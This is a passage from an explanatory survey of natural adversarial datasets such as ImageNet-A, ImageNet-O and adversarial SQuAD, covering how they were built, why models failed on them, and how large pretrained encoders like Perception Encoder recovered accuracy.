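# Natural adversarial datasets: where large pretrained vision and language models fail, and why

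## What is a natural adversarial example, and what can it show about a model?

A natural adversarial example is a real, unmodified input, such as a photograph, chosen because machine-learning models get it wrong even though people can get it right. A natural adversarial dataset is a test set whose builders chose or wrote inputs to make models fail, while keeping them recognisable or readable to people. Many such datasets appeared from 2017 onwards, when models were approaching human scores on the standard tests and some researchers doubted that the scores meant what they appeared to. The best known are ImageNet-A (classifying photographs), adversarial SQuAD (answering questions about a paragraph) and Adversarial NLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another).

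*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019), which introduced ImageNet-A, describes unaltered pictures of an American alligator swimming. Image classifiers of the time labelled the animal a cliff, a lynx or a fox squirrel, depending on the frame. They also misclassified photographs of dragonflies, apparently because they relied too heavily on colour and texture.

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017), which introduced adversarial SQuAD, gives an example in text. A paragraph about Super Bowl 50 mentions that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. When asked which quarterback was 38 in that game, a reading system correctly answered John Elway. Jia and Liang then added a sentence to the end of the paragraph, saying that a quarterback named Jeff Dean wore jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". The system changed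 its answer to Jeff Dean. The added sentence has the wrong number and the wrong game, and doesn't mention anyone's age, so it does not mislead an attentive reader.

Those systems are small and old by the standards of 2026. It is fairly clear that larger models fail less often on ImageNet-A. The best image model in *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 92.6%, while Hendrycks and colleagues had put human accuracy at roughly 90%. This leaves open whether larger models also fail less on other datasets, and what explains the failures that remain.

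### Test sets, scores and distributions

A test set is a collection of inputs with known correct answers that developers keep out of training. Accuracy is the share of the test set that a model gets right, and the error rate is the remainder. For a model $f$ and a test set $S$ of inputs $x$ with correct labels $y$, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, write the error rate as

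$$L_S(f) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S} \mathbb{I}[f(x)\neq y],$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. What people usually want to know is a different quantity, $L_D(f)$: the chance of a mistake on a fresh input from the distribution $D$, the whole imagined supply of inputs from which the test set is one sample. Test error is a fair stand-in for it only as long as future inputs come from the same supply.

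When the answer is a phrase, all-or-nothing scoring is too harsh, so researchers use F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's words that are in the correct answer) and recall (the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave). SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, uses F1. It has 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, each with a stretch of the paragraph as its answer (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). If the correct answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model returns "monsoon trough", precision is 2/2 and recall is 2/4, since SQuAD's scoring ignores articles such as "the". F1 is then 0.67, while an exact-match score would be zero.

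The training distribution is the source of a model's training data. Test inputs are in-distribution if they come from the same source and out-of-distribution if they come from another. A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the test data.

### What a large pretrained model is

The image classifiers that failed on the alligator were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people had sorted into 1,000 classes. The standard example is ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer neural network. A pretrained model learns first from a very large, general dataset, and then sometimes from examples of a particular task.

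In vision the pattern comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. It has one network for images and one for text. Training moves each picture's numerical representation (its embedding) closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other pictures' captions. This allows zero-shot classification, which needs no training examples for the task. As *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) explains, the model embeds the image and the text of every candidate label, then picks the label whose embedding is closest to the image's. Alternatively, developers can freeze the model and train a small classifier, called a linear probe, on top of it with labelled data. Models and their training datasets have grown a good deal since ResNet-50. The Perception Encoder of Bolya and colleagues has about 2 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training)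 and learned from 5.4 billion pairs of images and captions.

A large pretrained language model learns by predicting missing or upcoming words across a huge body of text, and can then perform a task given an instruction or a few examples. Vision-language models combine a vision model with a language model. LLaVA, for instance, feeds the output of CLIP's image network into a language model, which answers questions about the picture.

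With models of this size, the line between in-distribution and out-of-distribution blurs. ImageNet-A's photographs came from public websites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, and the new encoders learn from public web images, so a picture far from anything in ImageNet may be quite close to something among 5.4 billion captioned images. The labels "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" can mislead in current work too. *AdaLoop* (2026) reports zero-shot scores on 24 visual puzzle tasks. GPT-6 Astra gets 92.6% on the in-distribution version and 80.6% on the out-of-distribution version, and Claude Opus 5.5 gets 71.3% and 48.7%. Because a zero-shot test involves no training on either version, the drop may just mean that the out-of-distribution puzzles are harder.

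### Four ways to make a test harder

**Tiny computed pixel changes.** This is what "adversarial example" meant originally, and often still means. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the change to an image that would most increase a network's error, and found that a hardly perceptible one was enough to make the network misclassify it. The same change could also fool a second network that had learned from different data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a cheap recipe. For each pixel value, compute whether raising or lowering it would increase the model's cost $J$ (its penalty for being wrong), then move every value by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

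$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\eta$ for the change added to the image. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the change works because networks behave almost linearly. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, it shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. No single pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$, but the small changes add up over the roughly 150,000 input values in a modest colour image. On ImageNet, a step about the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image changed one network's label. Twelve years later, *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) describes large vision-language models, including closed commercial ones, as still vulnerable.

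**Synthetic corruption.** Noise, blur, fog and heavy JPEG compression also damage an image, but nobody tunes them to a particular model. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths to the ImageNet images. In their terms this measures average-case performance over a set $C$ of corruptions,

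$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[P(f(c(x))=y)\big],$$

whereas an attack on the pixels measures the worst case over all changes $\delta$ smaller than some budget $b$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|<b} P(f(x+\delta)=y).$$

**A fresh natural sample.** Recht and colleagues altered no images at all. They repeated the procedure that had produced ImageNet's test images, with the same photo site, a similar range of upload dates and the same instructions to the labellers, and obtained 10,000 new pictures, now known as ImageNetV2. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points; the best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. To find out why, they split the difference between the error on the old set $S$ and on the new set $S'$ into three parts:

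$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'}).$$

The last term is sampling error, which with 10,000 images is about one percentage point either way. The first is the effect of a decade of tuning models against one test set. If tuning had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost slightly less than the old ones. That leaves the middle term, a shift between two distributions that the builders had tried hard to make identical. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

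A natural adversarial example is a natural input that someone chose or wrote because models fail on it. For images, researchers usually use adversarial filtering, in which they gather many candidates, run a filter model on them, and keep the ones it gets wrong. For text, they often use model-in-the-loop collection. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a platform where people write examples and see at once whether they fool a live model, while other people check that the intended answer is right. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) has since extended the method to medicine with anatomical images.

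Researchers use "natural adversarial" more loosely than these headings suggest. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) apply it both to objects with a misleading word stuck on them and to images generated from prompts that an algorithm optimised to fool a classifier. Neither is a natural adversarial example in the narrow sense that matters here, because someone has altered the scene or generated the image.

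### Pixel changes and natural inputs test different things

Models that resist computed pixel changes mostly don't cope better with odd photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a network trained on pixel attacks, and its accuracy on ImageNet-A was 1.68%, against 2.17% for an ordinary ResNet-50. This is weak evidence on its own, because both networks got nearly every image wrong and the gap is only about 37 images out of 7,500. The 2026 comparison by Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues is more persuasive because its models scored well above zero. Versions of CLIP hardened against pixel attacks scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A, lower than ordinary CLIP, although the two did comparably on standard ImageNet images.

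In a broader study, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic shifts carried over little or not at all to natural ones. Neighbouring video frames, which differ only slightly to the eye, were a partial exception. On these, networks hardened against pixel attacks did better than their ordinary accuracy predicted, a surplus that Taori and colleagues call effective robustness. But hardening had lowered their ordinary accuracy so much that, on one of the two video sets, the hardened ResNet-50s still averaged 8.5 points below the plain version.

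A pixel attack leaves the content of a picture unchanged, so a model resists it by ignoring small changes to the pixels. Ignoring such changes doesn't help the model recognise an alligator half under water, because the picture shows a different view of the animal.

Adversarial SQuAD fits awkwardly into this scheme. Taori and colleagues count a test as natural only if its inputs are unmodified, so by their rule a paragraph with an added sentence is synthetic. Jia and Liang, however, contrast their method with pixel attacks. A pixel attack exploits oversensitivity, in which the model treats two images with the same content as different. The added sentence, called a distractor, exploits what they call overstability, in which the model treats a sentence that merely shares words with the question as if it answered the question. Crowdworkers also corrected the distractors into grammatical English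 and removed any that conflicted with the right answer. On balance, adversarial SQuAD belongs with the inputs that people write to make models fail, though a distractor like the one about Champ Bowl XXXIV would not appear in an encyclopedia.

### The human score, and why a low score does not explain itself

Blurred pictures, wrong labels and unanswerable questions would lower a model's score without revealing anything about the model. Researchers can check for these problems by measuring human accuracy on the same test. When Jia and Liang added one randomly chosen distractor to each paragraph, human F1 fell only from 92.6 to 89.2. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, trained five people to label images in all 1,000 classes. These people did equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while every model did worse on ImageNetV2.

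Human scores are estimates too, and they depend on who took the test and how. For SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues reported a human F1 of 86.8, treating one crowdworker's answer as the prediction. The benchmark's later figure was 91.2, which models passed in September 2018 according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). Jia and Liang's 92.6 comes from a majority vote of three people on a sample of the questions. A model two points above "human level" has closed the gap, but it would be rash to conclude more than that.

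Even a wide gap between model and human accuracy can have several causes. The labels may be flawed. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) traces a substantial part of the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 to images that show more than one valid object, where a model can correctly name one and still be marked wrong. This can't explain the whole drop, since Shankar and colleagues had annotated the images with multiple labels and still saw every model's accuracy fall. The way examples were selected may also contribute. A model used to filter a dataset scores near zero on the remaining examples because the builders removed every example it got right. The training data may also have lacked a certain kind of input, or the model may rely on a shortcut, a cue such as a background that predicts the label in training without defining it.

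Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, found a way to separate some of these. They took a model that fails on a hard test, trained it briefly on a few examples from that test, then measured it on both the hard test and the original one. If the gap between the two scores closes and the original score holds, the training data lacked something that a few examples could supply. If neither score changes, the weakness lies in the model. If the original score falls, the two datasets probably conflict, and the model may have picked up a quirk of the hard test.

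All three outcomes occurred. One test of inference between sentences added the words "and true is true" to the second sentence, and training on 100 examples closed more than 90% of the gap for one of the models. Misspelled words stayed about as hard as before. On a test of numerical reasoning, training on 100 examples closed the gap entirely but lowered the model's score on the original data. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could get more than 80% of that numerical test right without any arithmetic. Results on Adversarial SQuAD were similar to those on the numerical test. After training on 400 examples, one reading model recovered over 60% of what it had lost but got worse on ordinary SQuAD, most likely because it had learned to exploit the distractor's fixed position at the end of the paragraph.

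## How was ImageNet-A built, and have larger models recovered on it?

Models have recovered on ImageNet-A, with accuracy rising from about 2% for the ResNet-50 of 2019 to 92.6% for Meta's Perception Encoder in 2025. It is less clear how much of the recovery comes from model size, because newer encoders (networks that turn a picture into a numerical representation) also differ in training data, input resolution and training procedure. The scores also depend heavily on which photographs went into the dataset.

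### From 81,413 dragonflies to 80

Hendrycks and colleagues first chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes so that any confusion between two of them would be a serious mistake, like taking a Persian cat for a candle, rather than a forgivable one, like taking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. They left out rare classes (snow leopard), objects whose appearance has changed since 2012 (iPod), vague shapes (spiral), common backdrops (valley) and overlapping classes (honeycomb and bee house).

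They then collected candidate photographs. Those of animals came largely from iNaturalist, where people post and identify pictures of wildlife, and those of objects from Flickr, where users tag their own photographs. They found more through the search engine DuckDuckGo. ImageNet's own test images would not have been enough, because for some classes none would have passed the first filter.

The filter consisted of two ResNet-50 networks. One had learned all 1,000 classes and then had extra training on the chosen 200. The other was an ordinary 1,000-class network of which the builders read only the 200 relevant outputs. Each network classified ten crops of every photograph, and if any crop produced the correct label, the builders threw the photograph out. They also threw it out if either network gave the correct label more than 15% confidence. Write $p_i(k \mid x)$ for the probability that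 network $i$ gives to class $k$, and $c_j(x)$ for the $j$-th crop of photograph $x$, whose true class is $y$. A photograph then survived only if

$$\arg\max_k\, p_i(k \mid c_j(x)) \neq y \ \text{ for every } i \text{ and } j, \qquad \text{and} \qquad p_i(y \mid x) \leq 0.15 \ \text{ for both } i.$$

The second condition rules out near misses.

Some confusions, such as the one between Persian cats and lynxes, turned up far more often than others. To keep them from dominating the dataset, the builders made a shortlist in which each confusion appears at most 15 times. Graduate students then spent several months picking photographs from the shortlist by hand. They had memorised the class list so that they could reject any picture that showed two of the classes, and they also rejected pictures that were unclear or wrongly labelled. They ended up with 7,500 photographs, an average of about 38 per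 class.

For dragonflies, the builders downloaded 81,413 photographs from iNaturalist. Filtering with the two networks removed 89% of them, leaving 8,925, and the cap on repeated confusions cut these to 1,452. Since no confusion could appear more than 15 times, the networks must have misclassified dragonflies as at least 97 different things. The students chose 80 of the 1,452, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that hundreds more would have qualified if time had allowed. About one in a thousand of the downloaded photographs ended up in ImageNet-A, so a score on the dataset does not estimate how often a classifier fails on dragonflies in general.

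Hendrycks and colleagues filtered more harshly than was usual at the time. They kept only the hardest examples, whereas builders of language datasets removed just the easiest.

ImageNet-A's builders also used the Fréchet Inception Distance to measure how far the dataset is from ordinary ImageNet pictures. This metric compares the average and the spread of a network's internal features over two sets of images, and is near zero when the sets are alike. It is 0.99 between ImageNet's validation and test images, and 50.40 between ImageNet-A and the validation images. Despite this difference, the builders roughly estimate that their graduate students, who had studied the list of classes, would label about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly.

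### Scores from 2019 to 2021

The two filter networks fail on ImageNet-A by construction, but the builders were surprised by how completely other networks failed too. A new ResNet-50 that they trained from scratch scored 2.17%. DenseNet-121, which has a different design, scored 2.16%, and AlexNet, which started the deep-learning boom in 2012, scored 1.77%. Random guessing among the 200 classes would score 0.5%. On ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same classes, classifiers of the period usually scored 90% or more.

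| Model or training method, 2019–2021 | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.77% |
| ResNet-50 | 2.17% |
| ResNet-50 hardened against pixel attacks | 1.68% |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | 7.3% |
| ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 11.41% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.05% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% |
| Graduate students (estimate) | about 90% |

Hendrycks and colleagues tried three kinds of remedy. The least demanding was data augmentation, altering the training pictures to make the network less dependent on their details. One method repaints the pictures in the style of artworks, so that texture predicts the label poorly. It raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by 0.13 percentage points, although it had worked well against synthetic noise and blur. Covering random patches of the picture brought accuracy to 4.4%. Mixup, which blends two pictures and their labels, reached 6.6%.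 CutMix, which pastes a piece of one picture into another, did best at 7.3%.

Adding labelled data had mixed results. A ResNet-50 pretrained on Places365, a large collection of labelled scenes, scored 1.56%, worse than the plain version. Another ResNet-50, trained on 80% of ImageNet-A, still scored below 2% on the rest. Under Liu, Schwartz and Smith's inoculation test, a failure that persists after training on examples of it points to a weakness in the model. But that 80% was only about 6,000 photographs, or 30 per class, each with its own complications, so the model may have had too few examples to learn from. Pretraining on a much larger dataset, ImageNet-21K, with roughly 14 million pictures in 21,000 classes, did help, raising the ResNet-50's score to 11.41%.

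Changing the network's design had the largest effect. A deeper ResNet with 152 layers scored 6.05%. Res2Net, which processes features at several scales inside each layer, scored 14.59% with 50 layers and 22.4% with 152. DeiT is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and relates every patch to every other. Its smallest version scored 7.25%, the middle one about 19% and the largest 28.2%. The middle version has about as many parameters as the 50-layer Res2Net, so size does not explain its lead of more than four points. The training might explain it, since DeiT uses Mixup, which alone had raised a ResNet's score by about four points.

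Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that better architectures were a more promising route than more data, which was reasonable given the data they could get. They noted that academic researchers rarely used datasets larger than ImageNet because of the computation required, and the largest public set of labelled natural images they knew of was ImageNet-21K, with 14 million images. Within a year or so, models trained on billions of captioned images had far exceeded all these scores. Those models were mostly transformers, so their architecture may also have contributed to the improvement.

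### What the mistakes looked like

After viewing tens of thousands of candidate photographs, Hendrycks and colleagues described several recurring mistakes. In some, the networks applied a label too broadly. They classified metal surfaces as sundials and thin radiating lines as harvestmen (long-legged relatives of spiders). They also labeled bicycles and circular shapes as tricycles, and keyboards and calculators as digital clocks.

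Other mistakes involved an object's surroundings. A classifier learns to attach one label to a whole picture, so anything that often appears beside an object can become evidence for it. The networks associated wood with nails, snow with shovels, dumpsters with garbage trucks, leafy branches with capuchin monkeys, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. Colour also misled them. A network confidently labelled one picture a banana, but labelled it correctly after the builders changed its colours.

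Heatmaps of the image regions that most influenced each prediction support some of these descriptions. But the descriptions cover only photographs that the builders collected because networks failed on them, so they don't show how often snow leads a network to the wrong answer rather than the right one. Experiments that crop the picture or replace the background test the effect of cues like snow more directly.

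### ImageNet-O

The same team also built ImageNet-O, a companion dataset of objects that belong to none of the classes the model learned, whereas ImageNet-A contains familiar kinds of object in unfamiliar pictures. A good model should give the objects in ImageNet-O low-confidence predictions. The team took ImageNet-22K, a much larger collection, removed everything in the standard 1,000 classes, and kept pictures that a ResNet-50 still assigned to one of those classes with high confidence. They then selected 2,000 clear ones by hand. For example, ImageNet has a class for triceratops, and ImageNet-O has pictures of *Tyrannosaurus rex*.

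Accuracy makes no sense here, because no available label is correct. Instead each picture gets an anomaly score, the negative of the model's highest class probability:

$$s(x) = -\max_k p(k \mid x).$$

The metric is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). If a user flags every picture whose score exceeds some threshold, precision is the share of flagged pictures that are anomalies, and recall is the share of anomalies that are flagged. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision, and the curve plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. A perfect detector gets 100%. The test mixes the 2,000 anomalies with 10,000 ordinary pictures (50 from each of 200 classes), so a random ranking gets 2,000/12,000, or 16.67%.

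ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, slightly worse than random. The 152-layer Res2Net reached 23.9% and DeiT-base 24.8%. These gains are much smaller than the same models' gains on ImageNet-A.

ImageNet-O is of little use for judging today's models. Its creators advise testing only models trained on the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes, because the task becomes trivial for a model trained on ImageNet-22K. If an encoder was trained on billions of captioned web images, its training data very likely included named examples of things in ImageNet-O, such as tyrannosaurs, so a good score would not show that it can detect unfamiliar kinds of object.

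### How accuracy recovered

The large gains on ImageNet-A came with models that learn by matching pictures to captions, as CLIP does. Bolya and colleagues trained a network with the plain CLIP recipe on 2.3 billion captioned pictures. It scored 68.3% zero-shot on ImageNet-A, more than twice DeiT-base's score.

Google's researchers had already achieved higher scores with private data. Their BASIC model scored 85.6% in 2021, and CoCa scored 90.2% in 2022, matching the human estimate about a year after DeiT-base scored 28.2%. Models that outsiders can download took longer to reach that level. In 2025, the largest version of Google's SigLIP 2 scored 90.5%, and the largest Perception Encoder later scored 92.6%.

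The table gives zero-shot results that Bolya and colleagues collected or measured, grouped roughly by size. "Parameters" counts only the image network, and "resolution" is the width of its input image in pixels.

| Model | Parameters | Resolution | Training pairs | ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP B | 0.1 billion | 224 | 10 billion | 76.2% | 45.1% |
| SigLIP 2 B | 0.1 billion | 224 | 10 billion | 78.2% | 55.0% |
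| **Perception Encoder B** | 0.1 billion | 224 | 5.4 billion | **78.4%** | **62.4%** |
| SigLIP L | 0.3 billion | 384 | 10 billion | 82.1% | 76.5% |
| SigLIP 2 L | 0.3 billion | 384 | 10 billion | 83.1% | 84.3% |
| **Perception Encoder L** | 0.3 billion | 336 | 5.4 billion | **83.5%** | **89.0%** |
| CoCa | 1.0 billion | 576 | 4.8 billion | 86.3% | 90.2% |
| SigLIP 2 g | 1.1 billion | 384 | 10 billion | 85.0% | 90.5% |
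| **Perception Encoder G** | 1.9 billion | 448 | 5.4 billion | **85.4%** | **92.6%** |
| BASIC | 2.4 billion | 224 | 6.6 billion | 85.7% | 85.6% |
| InternVL-C | 5.5 billion | 224 | 5 billion | 83.2% | 83.8% |
| EVA 18B | 17.5 billion | 224 | 2 billion | 83.8% | 87.3% |
| EVA 18B+ | 17.5 billion | 336 | 2 billion | 83.9% | 88.9% |
| LiT-22B | 21.7 billion | 224 | 15 billion | 85.9% | 90.1% |

The best models now do better on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet. Perception Encoder G gets 7.4% of the ImageNet-A photographs wrong, compared with 14.6% on ImageNet. This doesn't show that the ImageNet-A photographs have become easy, because the two tests use different labels. On ImageNet a model must choose among 1,000 labels, including near-identical breeds of terrier, while ImageNet-A uses 200 labels that its builders picked because they are hard to mix up. The number of labels can affect accuracy a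 good deal. On ObjectNet, a test made of household objects photographed in unusual positions and places, the same encoder gets 88.2% on the 113 classes shared with ImageNet and 79.0% on all 313. Some of the extra classes may be harder in themselves, but a longer list of labels also gives the model more ways to be wrong.

A fairer baseline for ImageNet-A is therefore accuracy on ordinary pictures of the same 200 classes, where classifiers already scored about 90% in 2019. The gap between the two accuracies was nearly 90 points then and is now a few points at most for the strongest encoders.

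The best encoders are about level with trained people on ImageNet-A, though the comparison is imprecise. The model's score of 92.6% is fairly reliable, because chance variation with 7,500 photographs is about 0.6 points either way. The human score is less certain because it is a round number for a small group of trained students. Some of the photographs that people miss may also have doubtful labels, and matching those labels wouldn't show that a model recognizes objects better than people do.

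Success on ImageNet-A's 200 coarse classes also does not carry over to finer distinctions. Many of its animal photos came from iNaturalist, and Bolya and colleagues also tested their models on a 2017 dataset from that site, which requires models to identify the species. Perception Encoder G scored 41.1% zero-shot, well ahead of SigLIP 2 g at 31.5%.

### Size, resolution and distillation

The larger Perception Encoders score higher on ImageNet-A, but the gains may not be due to size alone, because the three models also differ in image resolution and amount of pretraining. From B to L, accuracy rises by 5.1 points on ImageNet and 26.6 on ImageNet-A. From L to G, it rises by 1.9 and 3.6 points. G uses images 448 pixels wide, while B uses images 224 pixels wide, so G's images have four times as many pixels. G was also pretrained on 86 billion samples, counting repeats, compared with 58 billion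 for B and L.

After training the smaller models, B and L, in the normal way, Bolya and colleagues also distilled the largest model, G, into them. In distillation, a small network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one (the teacher), in this case G's scores for how well each picture matches each caption in a batch. Distillation from G, which is six times the size of L, raised L from 82.9% to 83.6% on ImageNet and from 85.6% to 88.9% on ImageNet-A. Before distillation and video training, G scored 91.2% on ImageNet-A, 5.6 points above L, which is a wider gap than the finished models show.

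Higher resolution helps on its own, and again it helps more on the hard photographs. When the input to the 17.5-billion-parameter EVA model was raised from 224 to 336 pixels, its score rose by 1.6 points on ImageNet-A and only 0.1 on ImageNet. A small or half-hidden object may need more pixels to be recognisable, although the comparison doesn't test that explanation.

Model size still appears to affect ImageNet-A accuracy when other differences between models are small. Two baselines used by Bolya and colleagues come close to a like-for-like comparison, since both used the plain CLIP recipe, images 224 pixels wide and no distillation. The B-sized network scored 74.2% on ImageNet and 50.2% on ImageNet-A. The L-sized network, with between three and four times as many parameters, scored 78.9% and 68.3%. The 18-point difference on ImageNet-A is nearly four times the difference on ImageNet, and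 it is hard to attribute to anything but size.

The pattern weakens among the larger models. Perception Encoder L, with 0.3 billion parameters, matches EVA 18B+, which has more than fifty times as many and takes images of the same width. InternVL-C, with 5.5 billion parameters, trails SigLIP 2 L, though InternVL-C works at a lower resolution. SigLIP 2 L beats the original SigLIP L by 7.8 points on ImageNet-A, even though the two models have the same number of parameters, resolution and number of training pairs. On ImageNet they differ by only a point.

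### Changes to training that helped the hard photographs most

Bolya and colleagues have the most detailed evidence on what did change. They kept an L-sized network's training data fixed at 2.3 billion pairs and its computing budget roughly constant while altering the CLIP recipe one step at a time. Each row below includes the changes above it.

| Change to the recipe | ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
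| Plain CLIP recipe | 78.9% | 68.3% |
| Start with small pictures and enlarge them in stages | 78.9% | 69.9% |
| Double the batch to 64,000 pairs | 79.5% | 71.8% |
| New optimiser with a higher learning rate | 79.9% | 73.5% |
| Final stage at 336 pixels | 80.4% | 79.2% |
| Extra encoding of each patch's position | 80.7% | 80.9% |
| Learned pooling of the patches into one representation | 81.0% | 82.9% |
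| Heavier data augmentation | 81.1% | 83.1% |
| Consistent features when parts of the picture are hidden | 81.3% | 82.8% |

Together, the changes added 2.4 points on ImageNet and 14.5 on ImageNet-A. The greater room for improvement on ImageNet-A doesn't explain the difference, because the changes also removed a larger share of the errors there, about 46% compared with about 11% on ImageNet.

Showing the network small pictures first halves the compute needed for training with almost no loss in performance, and the other changes use the compute this saves. A bigger batch makes CLIP's matching task harder, because 64,000 captions are more likely than 32,000 to include a wrong one that nearly fits, and the model has to learn finer distinctions to tell such captions apart.

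The final stage at 336 pixels brought the largest single gain, 5.7 points on ImageNet-A compared with 0.5 on ImageNet. Heavier augmentation (random cropping, changes of brightness and colour, mirroring) added only 0.2 points on ImageNet-A but 2.4 on ObjectNet. Augmentation had also done little for ImageNet-A in 2021. Training the network to produce the same features when parts of the picture are missing slightly lowered the score.

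Bolya and colleagues infer from this that ImageNet accuracy grows mainly with data, while robustness can grow with better training techniques. Their experiment supports the claim about technique quite strongly, but it provides little evidence about data because the experiment didn't vary it. The order of the steps may also matter, since a change that adds two points late in the sequence might have added more or less at the start. Differences of a few tenths of a point may be noise.

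The ImageNet-A result also calls for some caution because the team tuned the recipe to raise the average score over six tests, including ImageNet-A. Keeping whatever improves a test score tends to inflate the final result on that test. Recht and colleagues found hardly any of this effect on ImageNet after a decade of such tuning, so it probably accounts for little of the 14.5 points. But people who build encoders now know about ImageNet-A, which was new to them in 2019.

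Bolya and colleagues trained networks of three sizes with both the new recipe and the plain one. On ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, each increase in size helped distinctly more with the new recipe. Longer training also kept helping, almost linearly on most of the tests, up to the longest run they tried. The effects of size and technique are therefore not simply additive, and there may be no single answer to which of them closed the gap.

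Training on video raised accuracy further. The team generated captions for 22 million video clips and trained the finished image encoder on them, averaging the representations of eight frames per clip. In a trial run, ImageNet-A accuracy rose steadily from 90.3% with no video to 92.0% with 17 million clips, while ImageNet accuracy rose only from 83.9% to 84.2% before levelling off. The clips may have helped because they show objects moving, turning and passing behind other things, much as they appear in ImageNet-A. But the captions were also more detailed than those of ordinary web pictures, so the gain could equally have come from the text.

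### Encoders and chat models since Perception Encoder

Researchers have since tried to build encoders that do more jobs with fewer resources, and ImageNet-A has become one of many tests for them. *IronViT* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combined three existing encoders into one model by distillation. Perception Encoder G was the teacher for matching pictures to language, and the other two contributed spatial detail and skills useful to chat models. The resulting model is similar in size to a 0.4-billion-parameter SigLIP 2 and needed fewer than 100 million training images.

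The student trailed its teacher, Perception Encoder G, by about two points on ordinary ImageNet pictures (83.27% against 85.24%) and by about five on the average of four shifted test sets, including ImageNet-A (81.05% against 86.16%). Huang and colleagues suggest that the gap may be wider on unusual pictures because the student learned to match its teacher's image features without training together with the text network that supplies the labels. Perception Encoder L, whose distillation used pictures and captions together, had made its largest gain on ImageNet-A.

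The same team tested whether a smaller, cleaner image collection could replace a larger one. They started with 85 million pictures, removed broken files and duplicates, then pictures with nearly the same content, and sampled the rest so that common subjects no longer dominated. They trained on every version for the same number of steps.

| Training images | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
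| 85 million, unfiltered | 77.42% | 73.39% |
| 79 million, without duplicates | 77.28% | 73.48% |
| 64 million, without near-repeats in content | 77.87% | 74.55% |
| 40 million, balanced across subjects | 78.06% | 73.53% |

The improvement was not consistent on ImageNet-A, although Huang and colleagues describe it that way. The final balancing step erased nearly all of the gain from removing near-duplicate images. Still, the network did no worse on ImageNet-A with more than half of its training images removed. It was a student network trained with strong teacher networks, though, and a network that learns from captions alone might need the larger collection.

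The evidence on chat models that accept images comes mostly from other versions of ImageNet. In *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025) gave several of these models the full list of ImageNet classes and asked them to pick one for each picture. GPT-4o was right 77.2% of the time, Gemini 2.0 Flash 74.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62.9%. An openly available CLIP-style encoder got 84.4%, and a specialist classifier 90.9%. The study included ImageNetV2, drawings, artworks and corrupted pictures, but not ImageNet-A.

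The scores partly reflect how the models received the task. To save money, the team put several pictures into each request, and the reasoning model o4-mini did better with smaller batches. Its score of only 55.9% in the main test probably understates what it could recognise. The models are also several generations old.

*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) tests some newer chat models, including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, on ImageNet's own pictures. It uses GPT-4o as its closed commercial model because technical problems with OpenAI's interface made GPT-5 hard to evaluate reliably. All the models were more accurate on pictures with a single valid label, so part of their shortfall on ImageNet probably comes from pictures that show several things. ImageNet-A's builders had screened out such pictures by hand, so a chat model's score on ImageNet is a poor predictor of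 its score on ImageNet-A.

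## Why did one added sentence defeat reading models, and does it still?

Reading models in 2017 mostly looked for text that resembled the question, so adding a sentence that closely resembled it could lead them to a wrong answer. Larger models are much less vulnerable to this, but distractors that imitate a chain of evidence or a step in a calculation still mislead many of them.

### How AddSent writes a distractor

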